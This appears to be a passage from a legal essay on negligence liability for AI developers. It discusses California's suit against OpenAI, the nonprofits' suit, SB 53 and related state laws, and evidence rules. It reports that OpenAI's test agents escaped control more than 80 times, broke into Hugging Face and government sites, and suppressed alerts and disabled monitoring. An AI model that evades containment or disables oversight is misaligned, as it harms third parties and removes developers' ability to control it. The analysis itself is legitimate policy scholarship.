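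Bonta's lawyers say that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards when it experiments with its models. Some of this is unavoidable, because developers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. The better criticism is that a company testing models without those safeguards needs to contain them more securely and monitor them more closely.

### More than 80 losses of control

The state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to having lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

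Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The total is hard to interpret without OpenAI's definition of a loss of control, which might mean a break-in at another company or an agent opening a website it was not supposed to visit.

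The dates matter at least as much, because an incident that OpenAI knew about in May would be evidence that it had notice before July, while one from September would not. Some incidents were also discovered some time after they happened. The state says that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, but it lists attacks on foreign government databases among those that OpenAI or others identified after the Hugging Face attack. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the Australian incident until later, it proves that the containment was already failing in June, but not that OpenAI knew.

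Some later evidence also can't show what OpenAI knew when it designed the July test. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and in November it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites both. Anyone injured in 2027, however, could use them to show what OpenAI knew by then.

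The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, which described selected incidents only in general terms. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. A judge may have to settle this dispute early, because the state can't say much about the full set of incidents until it has the records.

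### The nuisance claim and the remedies

The state's second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, meaning its conduct unreasonably interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value, according to IBTimes UK. Jurors do similar weighing when they decide breach, although the state is trying to stop a danger and need not show that it injured a particular person.

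The best precedent for the state is probably *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). A California appeals court upheld a finding of public nuisance against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies had to help pay for removing the hazard. But in 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it did not think nuisance law should cover the marketing of a legal product.

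OpenAI could argue that the July attack hit one company, not a community. The state would answer that the same kind of agents reached other targets, and that a judge can act before they reach a hospital. The strength of that answer will depend partly on what the other incidents were.

California is seeking an injunction, civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the return of money OpenAI gained unfairly. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the injunction would make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The complaint's cover page asks for abatement, an injunction, penalties and "other equitable relief". It does not list compensatory damages for injuries, which are unavailable under the Unfair Competition Law, although KPBS mentions "monetary damages".

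The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control, each of the two named companies would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted each time OpenAI circulated a misleading statement, the total could be very large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted individual communications as violations.

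### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be singling out his company over a problem that all the major AI labs had found. He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. In a negligence case, this would be a weak argument from custom, because *The T.J. Hooper* allows a court to find a whole industry careless. The argument is even weaker against the deception claim, because if OpenAI falsely told people that its tests were secure, the insecurity of Anthropic's tests would not make that statement true.

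Pusateri also argues that OpenAI responded well. According to his statement in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company published a technical report, commissioned a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. These steps are good evidence against an injunction, because a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made, but they are little evidence of whether OpenAI's earlier statements were true.

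OpenAI's candour after the attack may also help the state. The company called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and described it as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls when proper safeguards are missing. Bonta could fairly ask which safeguards OpenAI thought were missing in July. The company might answer that it had believed its controls were adequate until the attack, which would be a reasonable defence if it had seen no earlier signs that they were inadequate.

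### The suit to stop new models

Public Citizen and the three other nonprofits that want to halt new models sued four days before California did. They also allege a public nuisance, but they quote the companies' alarming statements, which they say are true, whereas California mainly attacks reassuring statements that it says were false.

Platkin LLP's complaint in *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic PBC* lists many statements by AI developers and their executives about AI's risks. In 2015, Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was milder,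 mentioning safety concerns about cybersecurity, biological risk and keeping control of superintelligence.

These statements show that the people in charge have thought about catastrophe for years, but most would be poor evidence in a negligence suit over a particular model. Altman made his remark in the year he co-founded OpenAI, long before it had a product. Amodei's figure is a probability, which developers rarely give, but it covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments might do, so nobody could use it as the probability of harm from releasing one Anthropic model. A system card that reports a dangerous ability in that model would be much better evidence.

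The nonprofits cite incidents as well as quotations. They allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and that one submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are far less serious than human extinction, but they support the narrower claim that developers don't reliably control their systems.

The groups also have to show that they lost money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the dangers, Boston 25 News reports. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation can sue on that basis if it spent the resources responding to a threat to its mission and not preparing the lawsuit. The groups therefore plausibly have standing to sue.

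The order the nonprofits want may be a bigger obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists developing artificial general intelligence among the practices they call unlawful. No statute plainly forbids that, so they depend heavily on the nuisance theory. California judges can also decline to issue an order under the Unfair Competition Law if it would require them to make complex economic policy, and freezing the work of five of the largest AI developers clearly would. California's request for monitoring and secure test environments is much easier for a judge to grant. Florida's request falls between the two, asking for an order that bars OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's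 AI division*.

### What a negligence plaintiff could take from these suits

Neither California nor the nonprofits have to prove negligence. They seek no damages for injury, so they can win without identifying an injured person or showing that better testing would have protected anyone. No court appears to have ruled on either suit. Even if California wins on deception, the judge may find only that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. That would not establish negligence, because a company can exaggerate its precautions and still have taken reasonable ones. A company that honestly admits to poor precautions may also be negligent.

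A ruling on nuisance could be more useful to an injured person. If the judge followed *ConAgra* and found that OpenAI had knowingly created an unreasonable danger, the finding would overlap with what a negligence plaintiff must prove about notice and breach. California courts sometimes prevent a defendant from reopening an issue it fully contested and lost, even against a new opponent. But the issue must be the same, and a finding about how OpenAI contained its agents in July 2026 would not settle whether it had adequately tested its safeguards against a biological attacker. If OpenAI won, injured people who took no part in the case could still sue.

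A settlement would give them no findings to rely on, but the state might by then have obtained records that they could seek. The 80 incident reports would be especially valuable if they were dated and showed who had read them, provided the rules of evidence allowed jurors to see them.

People injured in the future would probably gain most from an injunction. Suppose a judge ordered OpenAI to monitor every agent it tests, and an unmonitored agent later shut down a hospital's computers. OpenAI could no longer tell jurors that monitoring was a voluntary step beyond what the law required.

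## What changes when a statute requires the framework

Unlike an injunction against OpenAI, a statute can bind every large developer. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The plaintiffs in the example case could therefore argue that the developer broke the law, and not just its own rule, when it released the model without finishing the outside test. Breaking a safety law usually counts for much more in a negligence case than breaking a company's own rule, and in some states it settles the question of breach.

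### When breaking a law proves carelessness

Lawyers call this doctrine negligence per se. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a car hit a buggy travelling after dark without the lights New York law required, killing the man driving the buggy. The trial judge had let jurors treat the missing lights as seriously or as lightly as they liked. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court thought this was wrong, because jurors can't relax a duty the legislature has imposed. Driving without lights was negligent in itself unless the man had an excuse.

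Under section 14 of the Restatement (Third), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute's purpose was to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. In *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), an English case, a storm washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens the law required. Pens would have kept the sheep on board, but the sheep's owner lost because the law required them to limit the spread of disease. Section 15 lists the excuses, which include having taken reasonable care to comply and having broken the statute to avoid a greater danger, but not having a launch date to meet.

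California uses a weaker version. Under section 669 of its Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the plaintiff passes the same two tests about the type of harm and the people protected. The judge applies those two tests, and jurors decide whether the defendant broke the statute and caused the injury. The defendant can rebut the presumption by proving it did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done.

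Complying with a statute is much weaker evidence of care than breaking one is of negligence. Under section 16 of the Restatement, compliance is evidence of care, but jurors can still find that a reasonable person would have done more. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog, for example, may well be careless. Courts occasionally treat compliance as enough, as California's Supreme Court did in *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993). A mother who read only Spanish had given her baby aspirin with a warning label in English. Regulators had considered foreign-language warnings but required only English, and the court decided to follow them.

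Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will not let engineers or standard-setting bodies decide what counts as reasonable care unless legislation expressly requires it. California's statute comes closer to such a requirement than a voluntary standard does, but how close depends on its wording.

### What California's SB 53 requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text is in *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws. The Act's main duties apply only to large developers, which are those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, including affiliated companies' earnings. The developer in the example case is presumably one of them.

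A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, risks from using models inside the company, and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Legislators chose the subjects but let the developer decide how to handle each one. For example, a developer could probably meet the third-party requirement by writing that it will hire outside assessors when its own staff see a need.

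A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop an outside test the day before a release and not explain why until four weeks later. Plaintiffs would then at least have a dated statement of the company's reasons to compare with its emails.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this summary. The developer in the example case would therefore have had to describe the outside evaluators' role just after it had stopped them.

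**Catastrophic risk.** The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
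- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The cyber category does not cover a hacker who directs a model at every step, because the hacker is providing the human oversight. Someone injured by that hacker would have trouble using SB 53. The act also excludes information that people could find in much the same form in a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model of the kind SB 53 covers), such as a textbook. A developer could not rely on this exclusion by showing that a rival's chatbot provides the same information.

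The attack in the example case probably fits the biological category, although the developer might say that helping people with basic training falls short of "expert-level" help. The developer would have a better argument if the attack had injured only 30 people. The plaintiffs could answer that the act concerns risk, and that a release which endangered thousands is the same type of accident even if most of them escaped injury.

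**False statements.** A covered developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer also may not make one about following its framework. Statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This ban is narrower than the Unfair Competition Law that California is using against OpenAI, under which an honest mistake can still be deceptive.

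**Incident reports.** A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition of a critical safety incident concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. An escape like the one that reached Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody, might not qualify unless the model had deceived its developer to evade its controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

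**Penalties.** A large developer that breaks these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. In the earlier example, finishing the outside test would have cost $5 million, so a company that skipped it and paid the maximum penalty for one violation would still have saved $4 million.

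### Whether the developer's own rule becomes the law's

The plaintiffs would rely mainly on the words "comply with". A developer that ignores its framework breaks a duty that the legislature imposed, even though the developer supplied the details. The plaintiffs also seem able to meet the tests in section 669, because legislators named biological attacks among their concerns and the public is the obvious group to protect from such an attack.

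The law already makes some companies' own procedures binding. Federal regulations require pipeline operators to prepare and follow a manual for operating and maintaining each pipeline, and regulators can penalise an operator for departing from it. That doesn't settle whether such a departure is negligence per se, but it makes the idea less odd.

A plaintiff may still be able to use SB 53 without a private right to sue under it. Someone who relies on section 669 is suing for negligence, which already exists, and uses the statute only to help prove breach. SB 53's closing provisions also state that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that New York and Illinois expressly ruled out private suits under their AI laws, while California included no comparable disclaimer. The developer could reply that California's legislators let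 employees sue over retaliation for reporting dangers, so they knew how to authorise private suits and chose not to give injured people one.

Both sides can cite *Elsner v. Uveges* (2004). California's Supreme Court read an amendment to the state's labour law as letting injured workers use state-enforced workplace safety rules to prove negligence by companies other than their employer. Public enforcement and negligence per se can therefore coexist. But the legislature had passed that amendment specifically to settle whether the rules could be used this way, and SB 53 has no provision that direct.

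The developer's best argument is that the reason for the doctrine doesn't apply here. Cardozo would not let jurors overrule the legislature's decision that buggies need lights. California's legislature decided only that AI developers should make a plan and keep to it, not that their models need outside tests. A presumption of negligence for skipping an outside test would fall only on companies that had promised one, so Boehm's objection in the Wal-Mart case still applies even though a statute now requires the framework.

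Section 669.1 of the Evidence Code supports the developer by analogy. Under it, a government agency's rules for its own employees don't trigger the presumption unless the agency has formally adopted them as law. So a police bulletin like the one in *Dillenbeck* can be evidence of carelessness without creating the presumption. The section applies only to public bodies, but a judge might doubt that a company's private rules should have more force than a police department's.

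Both sides could also quote the legislature's statement of intent. The legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The developer would argue that this separates the act, which is about transparency, from due care, which it leaves to ordinary negligence law. The plaintiffs would argue that the act would not need to impose a duty to "implement" safeguards if its only aim were to have them published.

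A judge could reasonably apply the presumption or decline to, and might apply it to a specific promise, such as an outside test before release, but not to a vague one, such as OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk. Where a rule is disputed, as in the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, the plaintiffs would first have to prove that the developer broke it. The Restatement excuses people confused by the way a legal requirement is presented to the public, but a developer that wrote the confusing rule itself deserves that excuse less.

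Winning this argument would give the plaintiffs only limited help. California jurors could consider the broken promise anyway under *Dillenbeck*. The presumption would require the developer to prove that it had acted reasonably, which would be difficult if its emails mentioned only the launch date. But section 669 applies only if the violation caused the injury, so the plaintiffs would still need evidence of what the testers would have found.

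### The temptation to promise less

SB 53's penalties already give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks. A presumption of negligence would give them a stronger one, because a claim for a mass-casualty attack would far exceed $1 million. The legislature described safety frameworks as an industry best practice in its findings, so it presumably did not want to make those frameworks worse.

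The framework still has to cover all ten subjects, and the attorney general can penalise the developer if it doesn't. Customers and journalists would notice if a company removed its outside tests. But within those limits, a developer could weaken its framework considerably by replacing "will" with "may".

A legislature could avoid the problem by attaching consequences to conduct that the developer doesn't define. Ramakrishnan suggests considering damages beyond compensation against a developer that wrongfully injures someone and had not used competent independent evaluators. He also raises the possibility of penalties for a developer that caused a catastrophe after omitting a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used, if the precaution might well have prevented the catastrophe. A weaker framework would be no defence under either rule. But he doubts that changes to liability would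 be enough, and argues that officials or independent experts should check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. The three laws impose similar duties on developers but differ in what they provide for an injured person. The table adds the EU's rules for comparison.

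| Law | When duties begin | Outside checks | Maximum penalty | Private suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Framework must address them | $1 million per violation | No express bar |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No audit requirement | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Expressly barred |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, but January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Expressly barred |
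| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Outside evaluation, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No right to damages in the Act |

New York almost adopted a rule much closer to negligence. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators then replaced that version by amendment with one modelled on California's, apparently without the ban. They copied California's statement about due care almost word for word. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2027.

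The New York act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Failing to file one would probably prove little in an injury case. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence was not itself evidence that he had treated a patient carelessly. New York later changed that rule for medicine, but the reasoning still applies to a missing disclosure statement, because failing to file one doesn't make a model more dangerous.

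New York courts treat the violation of a state statute that sets a specific duty as negligence per se, but the violation of an administrative regulation only as some evidence of negligence. A plaintiff there would therefore want the duty to be in the act itself, not in rules officials write under it. The act's express bar on private suits does not abolish ordinary negligence claims, but a judge might think that a plaintiff who used the act to prove breach automatically was evading that bar.

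Illinois's negligence doctrine is weaker for plaintiffs, but its AI safety law may give them better evidence. The state's courts treat violating a safety statute as prima facie evidence of negligence, which jurors may find outweighed by other evidence that the defendant acted reasonably. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its framework requirements, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in July 2026 despite what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls strong opposition from the Trump administration to state laws on AI developers.

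If an audit found that a developer had broken a commitment in its framework, and the developer had done nothing about it six months later, the audit would be powerful evidence against the developer. A clean audit would help the defence, though perhaps not much, because the auditor may have checked only whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework was adequate. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law.

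The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories to its safety and security chapter commit to write and implement a framework, assess risks before release, and report serious incidents. They also generally commit to independent outside evaluation, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

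An American plaintiff would struggle to use the code for negligence per se, because it is not a statute and the AI Act behind it addresses risks to people and markets in Europe. The code would be more useful as evidence of custom. A developer that had agreed to outside evaluation in Europe would find it awkward to tell a California jury that such evaluation was impractical, especially if it released the same model in both places.

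### Bills that would have protected developers

Some legislators have instead proposed shielding developers from liability if they publish and follow a safety framework. The broadest such proposal was Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which OpenAI supported. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release.

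Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model's unsupervised criminal conduct. A careless developer might therefore have to compensate the victims of an attack that seriously injured 99 people, but owe nothing if the attack had seriously injured 100. The bill would leave victims uncompensated in the cases where there are the most of them, though its defenders could say that only the largest claims threaten to bankrupt a developer.

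The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of subjects such as testing and safeguards, including "whether and how" the developer would use third parties, so a company could apparently qualify by writing that it would not use any. The developer in the example case would seem to lose the protection because it broke its protocol. But a developer with a similar protocol would be "deemed to have complied" if it agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements, or if it made an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Read literally, this provision might protect a developer that signed such an agreement but ignored its own protocol.

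An OpenAI spokesperson said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses, according to Fortune (2026). Weil called it "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak requirement. The text of SB 3444 makes his criticism hard to answer, because the bill would have let each company write most of its own standard. Limiting liability might be sensible for companies that meet a demanding public standard.

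The bill stalled when the Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, the deadline for moving it forward, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Lawmakers passed SB 315 instead.

California's SB 813 originally offered a similar bargain but lost almost all of it. The bill Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 would have let private organisations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in injury suits. By January 2026 the bill, sponsored by Fathom, instead proposed a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). An analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version with two sets of standards, one for meeting legal requirements and a stricter one for going substantially beyond them.

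Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much more limited law on 9 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent organisations that assess AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the system voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January.

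SB 813 does not create liability "solely for failure to comply" with one of its standards, so missing a standard would not be negligence per se. In a suit over harm from an AI system, it makes the performance of an audit to one of those standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the ordinary rule for evidence of compliance, though it oddly mentions only the performance of the audit and not its result. Having taken an audit would probably do little to persuade jurors if the developer had failed it. The developer in the example case would get even less help from this provision, because its testers never finished.

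Narrower proposals remain, including 2026 bills that Fryc lists in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont. These would protect developers from product liability suits if they tested and audited their systems in line with industry best practices. Developers would also have to give the state attorney general a data sheet listing the foreseeable risks they had identified and their red-teaming results. Texas already has a defence for companies that follow NIST's framework or a similar one, but it applies to enforcement of the state's AI law, not to negligence claims.

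Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which Ramakrishnan cites, a defendant can no longer argue that it isn't liable because the AI acted autonomously. A developer whose test agents broke into a hospital could still argue that it had contained them carefully, but not that the agents were to blame.

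## Whether the documents reach the jury, and whether that discourages candour

The new laws will produce more documents, such as incident reports and audits, but a document helps injured people only if they can obtain it and the judge lets jurors see it. Anyone can download a system card, but the emails and test logs in the example case would be harder to get because the developer might claim a privilege, a right to withhold relevant evidence.

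### Reviews run by lawyers

A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers if they were made for the purpose of legal advice. The privilege protects what people told the lawyers, but not the underlying facts. The developer could withhold a memo that an engineer wrote to its lawyers about the unfinished test, but the engineer would still have to answer questions about what happened.

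Many documents serve both a legal and a business purpose. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a dispute over such documents in *Greer v. County of San Diego* (2025). After deaths in custody and other serious incidents, a board of four commanders and the chief legal adviser of the San Diego sheriff's department met to discuss training, tactics and the risk of a lawsuit. Frankie Greer, who said he had been badly injured in the county jail, asked for the board's records on 12 deaths. The trial judge ordered the county to produce them because the board did more than obtain legal advice.

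The appeals court reversed that order by two votes to one. Under its test, a document can have only one primary purpose, and the majority decided that the purpose of these records was legal. The majority reasoned that lawyers have to find out what happened before they can assess liability, and that advice on avoiding future liability is also legal advice. California's state auditor had criticised the board for apparently caring more about lawsuits than about prisoners' welfare, and the majority cited this as evidence that the records were privileged. Judge Koh, who dissented, noted that some of the reports didn't record any lawyer attending. She would have removed the privileged parts and released the rest.

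An AI developer could set up a similar board. After the attack in the example case, when lawsuits would be almost certain, the developer would have a good claim to privilege over a review its lawyers ran. The claim would be much weaker for tests done before release, because a developer runs those mainly to decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Having a lawyer present wouldn't change that. A developer couldn't claim confidentiality for a published document, such as OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, though earlier drafts that its lawyers had worked on might still be privileged.

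### Honest self-criticism

Companies have also asked courts to protect candid reviews of their own conduct even when no lawyer was involved. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington protected the minutes of hospital staff meetings about improving patient care. Other companies then claimed the same privilege for their safety reviews.

In the Ninth Circuit case *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, sued his employer after slipping on deck and seriously injuring his back. He blamed oil leaking from a mooring fitting. The company gave him a few heavily edited extracts from the minutes of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest. The trial judge allowed this, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent.

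The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that no privilege of self-criticism protects voluntary, routine safety reviews carried out before an accident. It reasoned that companies have good reasons to do such reviews even without a privilege, including avoiding lawsuits and keeping a reputation for safety. It noted that car makers had kept doing them after *Grimshaw*, where a Ford memo on cost and feasibility had led to enormous punitive damages. It also thought the minutes could be invaluable to someone like Dowling, because they might show whether the company considered the leak dangerous and whether it had told anyone to fix it.

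An outside test of an AI model's safeguards resembles these reviews, so the developer in the example case would probably have to hand over the results. It might reply that SB 53, California's AI safety law, now requires it to assess catastrophic risk. The judges in *Dowling* accepted that it may be unfair to make a company give its opponents damaging assessments that the government required. But the court added that a privileged document must have been kept confidential, and the developer has to publish a summary of its assessments. The fairness argument is stronger for incident reports, which go to a state office and are exempt from the public records law. But that exemption is not a privilege, and it wouldn't obviously stop a plaintiff from requesting the developer's copy.

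*Greer* and *Dowling* are about federal law. In a negligence suit under California law, the state's privilege rules would apply even in federal court. Those rules are slightly better for plaintiffs on self-criticism. In *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996), a California appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for self-critical analysis because only the state legislature can create new privileges.

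### What the developer wrote

Once the plaintiffs have a document, the developer might object that it is hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement used to prove that what it says is true. Courts distrust hearsay because the opposing party cannot cross-examine the person who made the statement, but a party has little reason to complain that it could not cross-examine itself. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), a party's own statement is therefore not hearsay when its opponent uses it. California reaches the same result through an exception to its hearsay rule. A court would readily admit both the system card in the example case and the safety framework.

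Federal and California courts differ more over emails. The federal rule covers anything an employee said about matters within their job while they had it. California generally requires that the company authorised the person to speak for it, which is easier to show for a chief executive than for an engineer. Sam Altman's post that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level would probably be admissible in either court. An engineer's email warning that the safeguards were weak might not be admissible in a California court to prove that they were weak. The plaintiffs could still use it to show that the recipient had been warned, because for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the engineer was right.

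Only the developer's opponent can use this rule. If a developer offered its own system card to prove that its model was safe, the card would be hearsay. The developer would need another exception or, more persuasively, testimony from the people who ran the tests, who would have to answer questions about what they had left out.

The developer has some protection against selective quotation. If the plaintiffs read the jury one sentence from a system card, the developer can ask the judge to let the jury hear the passages needed to understand it. For instance, if the plaintiffs quoted OpenAI's cyber results for Astra, the jury would probably also hear that those results don't describe the default version of the model.

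A judge can also exclude evidence that is much more likely to inflame jurors than to inform them. Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world is a good candidate, because it would frighten jurors without helping them understand a model released a decade later. A finding about the model the attacker used would be much harder to exclude.

### What outsiders wrote

Because an evaluator's report is not the developer's own statement, it is hearsay if the plaintiffs use it to prove that the safeguards had a flaw, unless an exception applies. The developer may create one by repeating the findings in its system card as its own. Otherwise the plaintiffs could use the report only to show notice, and they would have to prove that the developer received it before the harm.

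Which reports the jury saw depended on their date in the First Circuit's *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry, Inc.* (1994), a suit against a maker of artificial limbs. The trial judge admitted reports from before the accident because they showed the company had notice, but excluded reports of later incidents. The appeals court upheld the exclusion. By the same reasoning, METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but it could be powerful evidence for someone hurt by escaping agents in December.

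In the example case, the outside testers' unfinished report would show which tests the developer knew were still to come. To prove that the safeguards were weak, the plaintiffs would do better to call the testers as witnesses, though the testers might be reluctant. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent evaluators used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on their voluntary cooperation for access to new models. A court can order testers to describe what they saw, but the plaintiffs also need an expert willing to explain why it mattered.

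### Changes made after the harm

Suppose that after the attack the developer rewrote its framework so that no manager could end an outside test early. Jurors might take this as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents plaintiffs from using such a change to prove negligence, and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code does much the same. These rules exist because a company might hesitate to fix a danger if its opponents could use the fix against it. Rule 407 extends beyond physical repairs, and a legal treatise's section, *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined*, lists changes in company rules among the measures it covers.

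The protection has several gaps. For one, plaintiffs can use a later change to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant denies it. Crushendo's *FRE 407 Subsequent Remedial Measures*, a study guide, describes a shop that puts down non-slip mats after a customer falls. The customer can't use the mats to prove carelessness, but can mention them if the manager testifies that mats weren't feasible. The developer in the example case should therefore be careful about telling jurors that a longer test was impossible.

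The change must also come after the injury. The attack came months after the release, and if the developer had reinstated the full outside test in between, plaintiffs could use that decision to argue that it had realised its mistake and left the model available anyway.

California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that section 1151 also doesn't cover claims in strict products liability, whereas the federal rule does. If the plaintiffs brought both negligence and strict liability claims in a state court, jurors might hear about the new framework on the strict liability claim and then have to ignore it on the negligence claim, though it is doubtful that many could.

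Most courts don't extend the rule against evidence of later repairs to investigations. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court let jurors see an equipment maker's analysis of what went wrong after a forest products company sued it. The analysis had led to changes, but the court didn't regard it as one of them. Massachusetts courts are stricter and also exclude the results of a defendant's own investigation into an accident, according to notes on evidence law published by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts.

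If OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack came up in a suit over that attack, a judge might admit the account of what the agents did but remove the list of new safeguards as later repairs. In a suit over a second attack months later, the same list would predate the harm, so it would show what OpenAI already knew how to do.

The rules therefore protect a developer more for fixing a danger than for discovering one. Its lawyers can keep some of the investigation after an accident from the jury, but jurors will usually see the tests that revealed the danger beforehand.

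### Whether liability rewards ignorance

Ramakrishnan regards the discouragement of candour as one of the most serious defects of tort law as a way to govern AI. If a company looks for dangers in its product and finds some, plaintiffs can use its records to help prove that the product caused their injury. They can also use the records to show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Market pressure already discourages companies from publicising risks, and the prospect of lawsuits discourages them further.

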